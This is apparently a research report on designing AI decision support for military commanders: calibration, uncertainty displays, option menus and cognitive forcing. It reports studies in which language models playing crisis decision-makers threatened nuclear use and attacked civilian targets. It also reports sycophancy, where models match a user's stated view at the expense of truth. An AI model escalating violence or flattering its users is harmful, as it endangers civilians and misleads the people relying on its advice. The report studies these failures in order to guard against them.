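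Averages can hide a complete failure in one region. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two older models whether fighting would escalate in 22 countries, giving them only the country and the period. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries with little English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, but it occurred in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of 120 cases from heavily covered countries and missed all five escalations that occurred.

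The models had so little information that they could hardly have distinguished one month from another, which makes their constant answers less surprising. But adding recent counts of violent events made both models' forecasts worse in the neglected countries. A simple statistical formula that used 11 facts about recent fighting, and no country names, did better overall than either model. Newer models may well have improved, and a headquarters could check by testing a system separately on the countries of interest.

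### When a model writes "likely"

Official lexicons such as Directive 203 add another step, because the system has to turn its estimate into a word and the reader has to turn the word back into an estimate. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions describes, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, both positive ones such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely", the models gave higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at 37.

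The upward shift was about two points larger for the negative expressions when the models gave only a number. That difference was on the edge of statistical significance, and it was not significant when the models also explained their answers. The general shift is better established, and it means that readers will tend to infer a lower probability than the model's word stands for. A 2026 USC Viterbi summary of a study of older chatbots describes the same problem. The chatbots used "likely" for a probability of 80 percent, while people took it to mean 65 percent. A commander who reads that an attack is "likely" would therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

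Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that expressed it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, missed by 15. Four other small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than if they had answered 50 every time. This matters if a headquarters uses a large model to write an estimate and a cheaper one to summarise it.

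Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models use expressions of uncertainty in practice. They collected answers containing these expressions, marked them right or wrong, and calculated the value for each expression that best predicted whether an answer was correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the value was zero for "likely", 0.36 for "very likely" and 0.68 for "almost certain". In studies of people, "very likely" was 0.85 and "almost certain" was 0.92.

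The values describe how reliable GPT-4o's answers were on one set of questions, so they don't show that it means "impossible" when it writes "likely". Duan and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data make the values for rare expressions unstable. Three unrelated expressions have exactly the same value, 0.355, which suggests that there was little data behind each. The finding still points to a danger that a test of definitions would miss, which is that a model can define "very likely" much as people do and then attach it to answers that are usually wrong. Its readers would then be too confident, whereas the differences in definition lead them to infer probabilities that are too low.

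Telling a system to use an agency's lexicon can therefore standardise its vocabulary without making its forecasts better calibrated. It would be safer for the model to output a number and an ordinary program to look up the official term, so that 70 percent always becomes "likely" in an American report. The report would print both, and any model that later summarised it would have to copy them unchanged. Testers could then check whether events the system calls "likely" happen 55 to 80 percent of the time.

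### What uncertainty marks do to readers

Even an accurate warning is useful only if it changes what people do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American university graduates who did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before giving their own.

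The researchers divided participants at random into four groups of 48, who saw the same AI answers with different marks:

- One group saw no uncertainty at all.
- Another saw a bar showing a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the model had written itself.
- A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- The last saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. The shading came from the probabilities the model had computed while choosing its words.

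Shading single words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 percent. The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether the AI was right. Agreement may have risen because a few red words make the rest of the text look verified. But the shading is based on word probabilities, which are a poor guide to truth. If "lorry" and "truck" are both likely, the model's choice will be marked red even when it has identified the vehicle correctly, and a false statement will stay unmarked if its words have high probability.

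The single score for the whole answer left agreement unchanged, at 65.7 percent, but lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. The diagram lowered it further, to 3.96. Confidence in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. The drop in self-confidence may have been an improvement, because people who got about a third of the questions wrong had little reason to be so sure. A commander's staff might not consider it an improvement if the commander became less sure of a sound judgment while trusting the AI as much as before.

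The most troubling result for a headquarters is that the diagram made people check outside sources less. People with the diagram clicked on links in 31.8 percent of cases, compared with 55.7 percent for those without marks, and searched the web in 24.7 percent, compared with 34.2 percent. They seem to have treated the model's statements of uncertainty as a substitute for checking. In the case of the Chinese ship, people could find the mistake only by checking outside sources.

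None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent with no significant differences. Information about uncertainty may still be useful, because the scores came from a small model and such scores are often overconfident, which limits how much any display of them could help. The formats also differed in more than their level of detail. A diagram takes longer to study than a bar, and a different diagram might have had a different effect. The increase in agreement only just reached statistical significance in an experiment that measured about ten outcomes, so the result needs repeating, preferably with officers and military questions.

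A smaller study suggests a better use for the same signals. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 18 people check long AI answers under a limited budget, using either plain confidence marks or a display that linked each doubtful claim to evidence and possible next steps. With the second display, they checked more efficiently and found the work less demanding. The researchers had designed that display themselves, and the sample was very small. Still, a note such as "this claim rests on one source, which the naval attaché can confirm" gives an officer a specific next step, which marking a doubtful word in red does not.

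### What to compute and what to test

The model is the right source for the probability of a precisely defined event, given the evidence it has. It can also report how much its answers vary over repeated runs and how far the estimate moves when the software removes one source. If the chance of attack falls from 70 to 30 percent without one particular intercept, the commander knows that the staff should authenticate that intercept first. These measures all come from the system itself and don't include an outside check on the estimate.

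People outside the model have to establish whether the sources are genuine, whether the situation resembles those in the tests, and how often similar forecasts have come true. They also have to turn raw scores into probabilities. In one test, Duan and colleagues measured the agreement among GPT-4o's answers. This measure had an average calibration error of 0.67 when they simply rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and 0.05 after they fitted it to questions with known answers. Those questions were mathematical and medical. For strategic questions, the only equivalent is a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. Somebody other than the supplier should keep that record, because the supplier has an interest in making it look good.

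The two kinds of information belong next to each other on the screen. In place of "Confidence: 70%", a commander might read:

"The system estimates a 70 percent chance that a brigade will cross the river within seven days. Of 40 earlier troop movements that it rated 60 to 80 percent likely, 22 happened. It has no track record of forecasting decisions to start a war."

A commander who would reinforce the border if the chance of a crossing exceeded 60 percent should hesitate to act on the system's 70 percent forecast, because similar forecasts have come true only 55 percent of the time. That frequency is based on 40 cases, so it is uncertain by about 8 points either way. If the crossing would start a war, the record is also a weaker guide, because it comes from a different kind of question.

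## Should the system recommend one option, rank several or only set out evidence?

A commander who knows that an enemy brigade has roughly a 55 percent chance of crossing the river still has to decide how to respond. An AI decision-support system can recommend one course of action, rank several, argue for and against each, or present only the facts. These formats leave the commander different amounts of work and can steer the decision in different ways.

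### One choice in four formats

Suppose the commander has one reserve brigade. The software has evaluated moving it to the river tonight, holding it at a road junction 40 kilometres back, and mining the riverbank.

| Format | What the screen shows | What the commander must still do | Where the pull enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Move the reserve to the river tonight" | Think of alternatives and of reasons against | Only one option is in view |
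| Ranked list | River first, junction second, mines third | Decide whether the ranking uses the right criteria | First place, and the scores behind it |
| Unranked options | The same three, each with a case for and against | Weigh the arguments and choose | The choice of options, their order, and the number and strength of the arguments |
| Evidence without a verdict | Convoys, cancelled leave, road times, no bridging equipment | Devise the options and judge them | The choice and grouping of facts |

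A ranking can hide a value judgment, even though it looks more open than a single recommendation. Suppose the software rates moving to the river at 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for avoiding escalation, and holding at the junction at 5 and 7. If speed counts for 60 percent of the total, the river wins by 7.0 to 5.8. If speed counts for 40 percent, the junction wins by 6.2 to 6.0. The commander should decide how much speed matters compared with the risk of a wider war, but if the ranking is shown without its weights, the commander can't see how that choice has already been made.

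Unranked options still have to appear in some order, which can look like a ranking. An option with five arguments in favour and one against also looks like a recommendation, even if the one against is that it might start a war. Setting out only the evidence avoids this, but it leaves a tired staff to do all the planning.

### Options that never reach the commander

None of the four screens mentions telephoning the other side's headquarters to ask what the brigade is doing. If that was the best option, no layout could have led the commander to it:

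chance of choosing the best option = chance that it is on the menu × chance of picking it from the menu

If the system's list includes the best option 70 percent of the time, and the commander picks it 90 percent of the time when it is listed, the commander will choose the best option 63 percent of the time overall. A commander who always picked it when it was listed would raise that to only 70 percent, while a list that included it 90 percent of the time would raise it to 81 percent. But a longer list is harder to choose from, and if the commander picked the best option only 70 percent of the time when it was listed, the overall rate would fall back to 63 percent.

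*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) centres on military workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander at all. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, distinguishes this "triage trap" from automation bias, which Talbert describes as a commander seeing several plausible targets and giving too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the other targets, and the commander can only approve the one that is left.

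The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training can make an officer more sceptical of a recommendation, but scepticism doesn't reveal what the recommendation leaves out. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer. Talbert contrasts this with the Patriot crews who helped to shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Those crews already had human observations that contradicted the computer, but gave them too little weight.

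The triage trap is partly a special case of automation bias, if that term is defined broadly enough to include missing what a system fails to flag. There is still a practical difference, because an air defence officer who gets no alert can check the radar, while a commander who receives a finished list may have nothing else to check.

In a training exercise that Talbert describes, an AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras gave low priority to the one at a side exit, where a man in a simple disguise left. Another sensor later suggested that he had gone, and an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert acknowledges that the anecdote proves little, but the analyst could identify the man only because the footage still existed and someone had a reason to check it. A headquarters could give its planners a similar chance to catch mistakes by having the software keep every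 option it rejects, with the reason. Human staffs also discard options, and good commanders ask them what else they considered.

### How software writes the menu

The published instructions for COA-GPT, an experimental planning system from the US Army Research Laboratory, show how assumptions get into a menu of options. The user supplies a mission, a description of the terrain and the position of every friendly and enemy unit (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). The software adds short passages of military doctrine and sends everything to a language model, the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo. Within seconds the model returns a named plan, a summary of the strategy and an order for each unit. The commander can then ask for changes in ordinary language.

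The researchers tested it in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. Several features of this set-up would be invisible to a commander who saw only the plans:

- The model could give only two kinds of order, to advance to a point while attacking anything on the way, or to attack a particular unit. Every unit had to receive one, and there was no order to wait, watch or stay in reserve.
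- The enemy's positions were known exactly. Its ground forces defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol, so a plan gained nothing by preparing for a surprise.
- The template told the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable. It did not ask for any reasons against the plan.

The scoring also assumed that losing a friendly unit matters as much as destroying an enemy unit or getting a unit across a bridge. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or sent back across a bridge. Suppose one plan gets ten units across, destroys twelve enemy units and loses eight of its own, while another gets eight across, destroys eight and loses two. Both score 140, although many commanders would strongly prefer to lose two units rather than eight.

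COA-GPT's best version scored higher than earlier AI methods and only 3.4 percent below a human expert, but its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could adjust during the battle. A commander who saw only the total score would not have known about the losses. Goecks and Waytowich also requested one plan at a time, so their test doesn't show whether COA-GPT can produce several options that really differ.

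Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, warns against relying on such measures in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, citing the American use of enemy body counts in Vietnam. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even accurate counts would have been poor evidence of the enemy's will to keep fighting. A game counts deaths correctly, but COA-GPT's score left out morale, civilians and what happens after the objective is taken.

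Newer systems can handle far more than two orders, but any system that tests plans by simulation still needs a set of permitted actions, a model of the enemy and a definition of success. It could state these above the list of plans, for example: "These plans assume that the enemy stays where it is, that every unit attacks, and that losing one of our units matters as much as destroying one of theirs." A commander who disagrees with one of these assumptions can then ask for plans based on a different one.

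### Evidence for and against the commander's own ideas

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that software should supply evidence for and against hypotheses the user puts forward, instead of making recommendations. Miller calls this "evaluative AI". A commander might say, "I think this is only an exercise", read the evidence for and against that, and then try "They will attack on Friday". The software may point out likely hypotheses, but the user decides which ones to examine.

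Miller's argument rests partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who did best quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. If commanders work the same way, a system that tests their first idea would suit them better than a long neutral list.

A weakness of this approach is that the user may never think of the right hypothesis. Miller's prototype for diagnosing skin lesions addresses this by listing seven diagnoses with the three most likely in bold. This is safer than deleting the other four, because a doctor who suspects one of them can still see it.

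One way to produce such evidence is to calculate how much each fact favours a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose fuel convoys appear before 80 percent of attacks and 40 percent of exercises. They are twice as likely before an attack, so their weight is log 2, or 0.69. Bridging equipment is still missing at this stage before 30 percent of attacks and 90 percent of exercises, so its absence has a weight of log ⅓, or −1.10. The total is −0.41, which turns even odds into a 40 percent chance of attack. Adding weights works only if the facts are independent under each hypothesis, so two reports of the same convoy would wrongly count twice.

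In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used this method to test the proposal on 302 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
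| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices, no answer | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People shown evidence on every price did best overall. Their probability estimates were slightly more accurate than those of the other groups, and they took no longer. Showing only the evidence on the answer while hiding the answer itself worked badly, apparently because people couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to support.

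When an AI is wrong half the time, any format that makes people follow it less has an advantage. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all three prices reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and with right answers by 6.6. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, these effects would cancel out at about 76 percent accuracy, and above that the recommendation would produce more correct answers. The real break-even point is probably lower, because someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

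A second experiment fits this rough calculation. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The AI was right for 15 of the 20 people in the pool. Average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.173 with a recommendation alone, 0.185 with evidence alone, 0.200 with no help, 0.201 with both a recommendation and evidence, and 0.230 when people had to click a button to see the evidence for or against. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the order may be due to chance.

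Only 57 of the 91 people in the group with buttons opened the evidence in every round. Le and colleagues had displayed it from the start, which may also help explain their better results.

Neither experiment fully tested Miller's idea, because the participants were not experts and chose between answers that the researchers had set, whereas a commander could add an option. Withholding a recommendation also does not protect people from misleading evidence. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw it chose medium, although the right answer was high.

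### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A compromise is to recommend an option and explain why, but research mostly suggests that bad explanations don't expose bad recommendations as hoped. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) note in *To Trust or to Think* that explanations don't appear to reduce over-reliance, meaning agreement with an AI when it is wrong, and that some studies suggest they increase it. In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made more errors with wrong AI suggestions than without AI, whether the suggestions came as plain labels, with written reasoning or with highlighted text.

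Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

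The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because following a coloured line was much easier than solving the maze. It made no difference in small and medium mazes. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too, so their theory did not predict exactly where explanations would start to help. Other studies in the series supported the general idea, finding that over-reliance fell when explanations were easier to check and when people earned more for correct answers.

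By this standard, "the brigade can reach the river by midnight on Route 5" is a useful explanation, because an engineer can quickly check the route's bridges and their weight limits. "The enemy will back down because its president fears humiliation" is not useful, because checking it takes as much work as making the original estimate. The mazes were also unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible error, whereas a language model can give a fluent and plausible reason for a wrong answer.

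A system can also give part of an explanation and leave the user to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. However, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), summarising earlier research in *AI Watchdog*, report that partial solutions did better than no explanation but worse than the complete solution. That makes sense if a complete solution is easier to check. A planning system might calculate how long each option takes and leave the staff to compare the risks, but these experiments don't show whether that would help when the answer can't be checked.

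Showing the underlying evidence may be more useful than explaining it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents behind the verdict on the same screen. Participants rated these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. An explanation that is wrong but reads well is therefore dangerous, because it gives readers no reason to check the documents.

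The participants also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed the names. For a commander, the identity of the source is part of the evidence, so an intercepted message should appear beside the claim that relies on it, with a note of where it came from. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

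### A neutral layout can contain a tilted menu

Four unranked options, each with equal space for arguments for and against, look impartial even if all four are attacks. In 2026, researchers at King's College London found that AI chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons in a war game (Desmarais, *AI on the battlefield*). Threatening to use the weapons is different from using them, and human players might have made threats in the same scenario. But a model that nearly always makes a nuclear threat when it plays a government may also include one in most of the lists of options it writes.

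*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as decision-makers in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average score for the civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

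These models are now old, and they were acting as players rather than advisers. The gap between them still matters, because a headquarters that replaced one model with another could get a much more violent list of options in the same layout. Testers can check for this by running one scenario many times and counting the proposed options that use force. They can then add facts that favour restraint, such as a credible offer of talks, and see whether the count falls.

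A headquarters could also require every menu to include waiting, withdrawing and talking to the other side. The commander at the river would then have seen the telephone call as an option. But this won't help much if the software describes the call in one dismissive line and the attack in three paragraphs. Talbert makes a similar point about targeting, where alternatives may exist in name only because reviewers have no time to consider them.

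### When a plain recommendation is better

If a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds, the commander has no time for a balanced discussion of the alternatives. Talbert accepts that machines may have to act faster than people can in missile defence and against swarms of drones, but wants to preserve slower judgment for deliberate and strategic strikes. US Army guidance similarly lets a commander who is extremely short of time have the staff develop only one course of action, to find an acceptable plan rather than the best one.

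The value of a recommendation depends on how much harm delay would do. Suppose a commander would choose correctly 80 percent of the time with a plain recommendation and 85 percent of the time after a full comparison. If there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy will cross the river during the comparison and make the choice worthless, the comparison succeeds 76.5 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.90), so the recommendation is better. If that chance is only 2 percent, the comparison succeeds about 83 percent of the time and is better.

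In Kornowicz's experiment, people given only a recommendation took 41 seconds per estimate, the same as people without help, while the groups given evidence took 52 to 57 seconds. The recommendation-only group also had the best average score, though this may have been due to chance. Giving only a recommendation is easiest to justify when the system has a long record of being right about the same kind of question. Such records are common for questions about incoming missiles but rare for questions about governments' intentions.

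Even a hurried recommendation can include one alternative and the fact that would favour it: "Move the reserve to the river by 22:00. If the convoys turn south, hold it at the junction instead." The commander can read that in a few seconds and will know what to watch for while the brigade is on the road. Questioning the recommendation should also be as easy as accepting it. As Talbert points out, if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five, people will tend to approve.

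## Does it help if the commander decides before seeing the AI's answer?

The simplest way for a headquarters to control when a commander sees an AI system's advice is to have the commander write down a judgment first. In some experiments, rules like this made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But they have often failed to make decisions more accurate overall, and in several experiments they had no detectable benefit. The rule does provide a record of the commander's view before the system's answer could influence it, which makes disagreement visible and helps the commander avoid counting the same advice twice.

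### Four ways to make people think first

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where hospitals use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and questions that make a doctor rule out an alternative. Four versions suit AI advice, and each targets a different cause of over-reliance:

- The commander records a judgment first. This targets anchoring, because the commander forms a view before the system's number can affect it.
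- The system delays its answer. This targets haste, since people may form a guess while they wait and then check whether the system's reasons support it.
- The system shows its answer only on request. This targets passive reading, on the theory that people pay more attention to advice they asked for. It may also reduce algorithm aversion, because unrequested advice that contradicts someone's first idea can provoke resistance.
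- The commander has to say why the advice may be wrong, or name an assumption behind it. This targets the tendency to think mainly of facts that fit the advice.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca and Malaya tested the first three versions in 2021 on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In some designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. Some participants worked without AI.

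| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

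Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 to 67 percent. If the same gains and losses applied to a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80 percent of the time. A commander might still accept lower accuracy if following a false warning would do more damage than ignoring a true one.

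When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, although their average ratings of the designs differed little. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they rated forcing 3.62 and immediate advice 3.78 on a five-point scale, a gap that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. Even mild dislike could matter in a headquarters, because busy officers may find ways around a step that seems to slow them down.

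### The appetite for effortful thought

People differ in how much they enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes consistent evidence that people high in this trait seek more information and process it more deeply. They might therefore use the pause that forcing creates to think, while others might wait for it to end.

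Buçinca and Malaya split their participants at the median of this trait and concluded that forcing mostly benefited the higher half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the higher half's rate of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 percent. The lower half's rate rose only from 3 to 6 percent, which may be chance. But forcing helped both halves almost equally with the easier task of finding the right ingredient, raising the rate from 8 to 29 percent in the higher half and from 9 to 26 percent in the lower half.

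Enjoying hard thinking did not protect people from wrong advice either. Without forcing, those who enjoyed it followed wrong advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the others, who made more mistakes of their own instead. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in this trait when they used AI to assess loan applications. A headquarters therefore shouldn't assume that a thoughtful commander needs no safeguards. It can also have a staff officer ask the questions aloud, so that less depends on the commander's temperament.

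### Where forcing has failed

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on a question closer to strategic warning, whether a psychiatric patient is at risk of becoming violent. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants, particularly those with low need for cognition, perhaps because thinking harder helps only if the person can find the mistake. Someone who looks again at a photograph of a meal may notice the rice, but a biased assessment of a patient, or of what a foreign government will do, can look plausible however long one studies it.

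Different wording worked better in a related experiment. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes how 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. Recommendations from a biased system made them choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but descriptive flags from the system did not.

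The evidence on asking for objections is unclear. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who only identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who only answered the "what if" question accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from the fourth.

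Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, but in their own robustness check, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 55 percent lower with that question than with no forcing. Participants considered the "what if" question more helpful, though it had the worst results before this adjustment. A staff that asks "What could go wrong with this plan?" may therefore feel more careful without catching more mistakes.

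A simple warning may do as much as a forced answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Without a warning, people followed 71.7 percent of the slanted recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7 percent. When the warning also required a written reply, the rate was 63.0 percent, which did not differ clearly from either of the other rates. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of the written reply. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias, including through "alert fatigue" among doctors, which is a reason to reserve forced answers for a few important decisions.

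Giving advice only on request has a different weakness, which is that people often don't ask for it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. When participants had to ask for the AI's answer, they did so in only about 27 percent of cases. Overall accuracy was no better than when the answer appeared automatically, because people missed good advice they hadn't requested. A commander who feels sure that no attack is coming is unlikely to ask, even though a warning would be most valuable then.

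### Human first or AI first?

Buçinca and Malaya cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own. A recent trial with doctors gives some evidence for the opposite. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first and then consulted the AI. For both groups, the AI then produced a table comparing the doctor's analysis with its own and criticising each diagnosis.

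The doctors scored 85 percent when the AI gave its answer first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first. They scored 75 percent with conventional reference materials alone, and the AI alone scored 87 percent. The three-point gap could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

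This result doesn't settle the question for a headquarters. The AI was much better than the unaided doctors, so any sequence that made doctors follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Following a less accurate system that closely would do harm. The doctors who answered first also gave their answers to the AI, so its second opinion was not fully independent. Even so, consulting it improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12.

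Seeing an AI's opinion first doesn't always lead to deference, but people who are good at rejecting an AI's mistakes can still do worse with it if it makes enough of them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a human second reader checked mammograms after either an AI or another person had assessed them. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8 percent) than when a person did (85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms.

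In the West Point experiment, the cadets always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and Kahn and colleagues reminded participants of their first answer before letting them change it. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice was therefore measured under cognitive forcing. They might have followed the AI more often if its answer had appeared first, as it does on many real screens.

### What a recorded judgment costs

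A commander's first judgment can itself become an anchor. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these agreed with their own judgment. This is partly reasonable, because a competent person's judgment is evidence about whether the AI is right. But a commander who starts with a mistaken view will tend to reject advice that could correct it.

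A few precautions might weaken this anchor, though they need testing. The commander can keep the first estimate in a private log, since an estimate announced to the staff would be embarrassing to abandon. The estimate can include a range and the reasons behind it, so that the staff can examine more than a number. After reading the advice, the commander can make a fresh estimate instead of answering "Do you want to change your mind?" The reminder at West Point may have encouraged participants to defend their first answers.

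In the medical trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer took 688 seconds per case, only 57 more than the AI-first group, and the difference may have been due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute or two is trivial in a planning process that takes days, but not in air defence.

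### An adviser that agrees too easily

If the AI is told what the commander thinks, its answer may echo that view. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *The humanitarian AI paradox* (2026) describes as language models' tendency to match a user's stated beliefs at the expense of the truth. A commander who types "I think this is only an exercise" may get a well-written case for that view and mistake it for confirmation.

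In the medical trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, even when the doctor's answers were already in the conversation. They then examined a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI had been given the doctor's three initial diagnoses, its own list still included all three in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The researchers made this comparison after the trial and the sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

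An AI's advice may repeat someone's ideas because they contain useful information, and not just to flatter them. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports that AI models did better when they received doctors' lists of possible diagnoses. But a commander who gives the AI their own view first can't tell from its advice whether it agrees for good reasons or is just repeating that view.

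People are also bad at noticing when a chatbot flatters them. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants flagged only 4 percent of the sycophantic messages and followed 77 percent of the recommendations in those messages, a higher rate than for any other kind of manipulation. They had little reason to be careful, since nobody would take the trip they were planning. Still, a headquarters would be unwise to rely on a commander spotting flattery.

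A more dependable remedy is to keep the commander's first judgment from the model until the model has produced its own estimate. The judgment should not appear in the question, in earlier messages in the same conversation or in the planning documents the model can search. A staff officer can then submit a neutral question, such as "What is the probability that at least one enemy brigade will cross the river within seven days?" Once the software has saved the answer, the commander can share the first judgment and ask for the strongest case against it. This order keeps the model's estimate independent and still lets it use what the commander knows later.

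The system needs some human guidance at the start. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) uses simulations and a demonstration on company mergers to argue that machine search adds more value when it follows informed human judgment. In the demonstration, humans chose which characteristics of a deal mattered, and the machine then worked out how to combine them. A commander can likewise tell the system which risks matter and which actions are off limits without revealing the answer they expect.

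### One planning cycle

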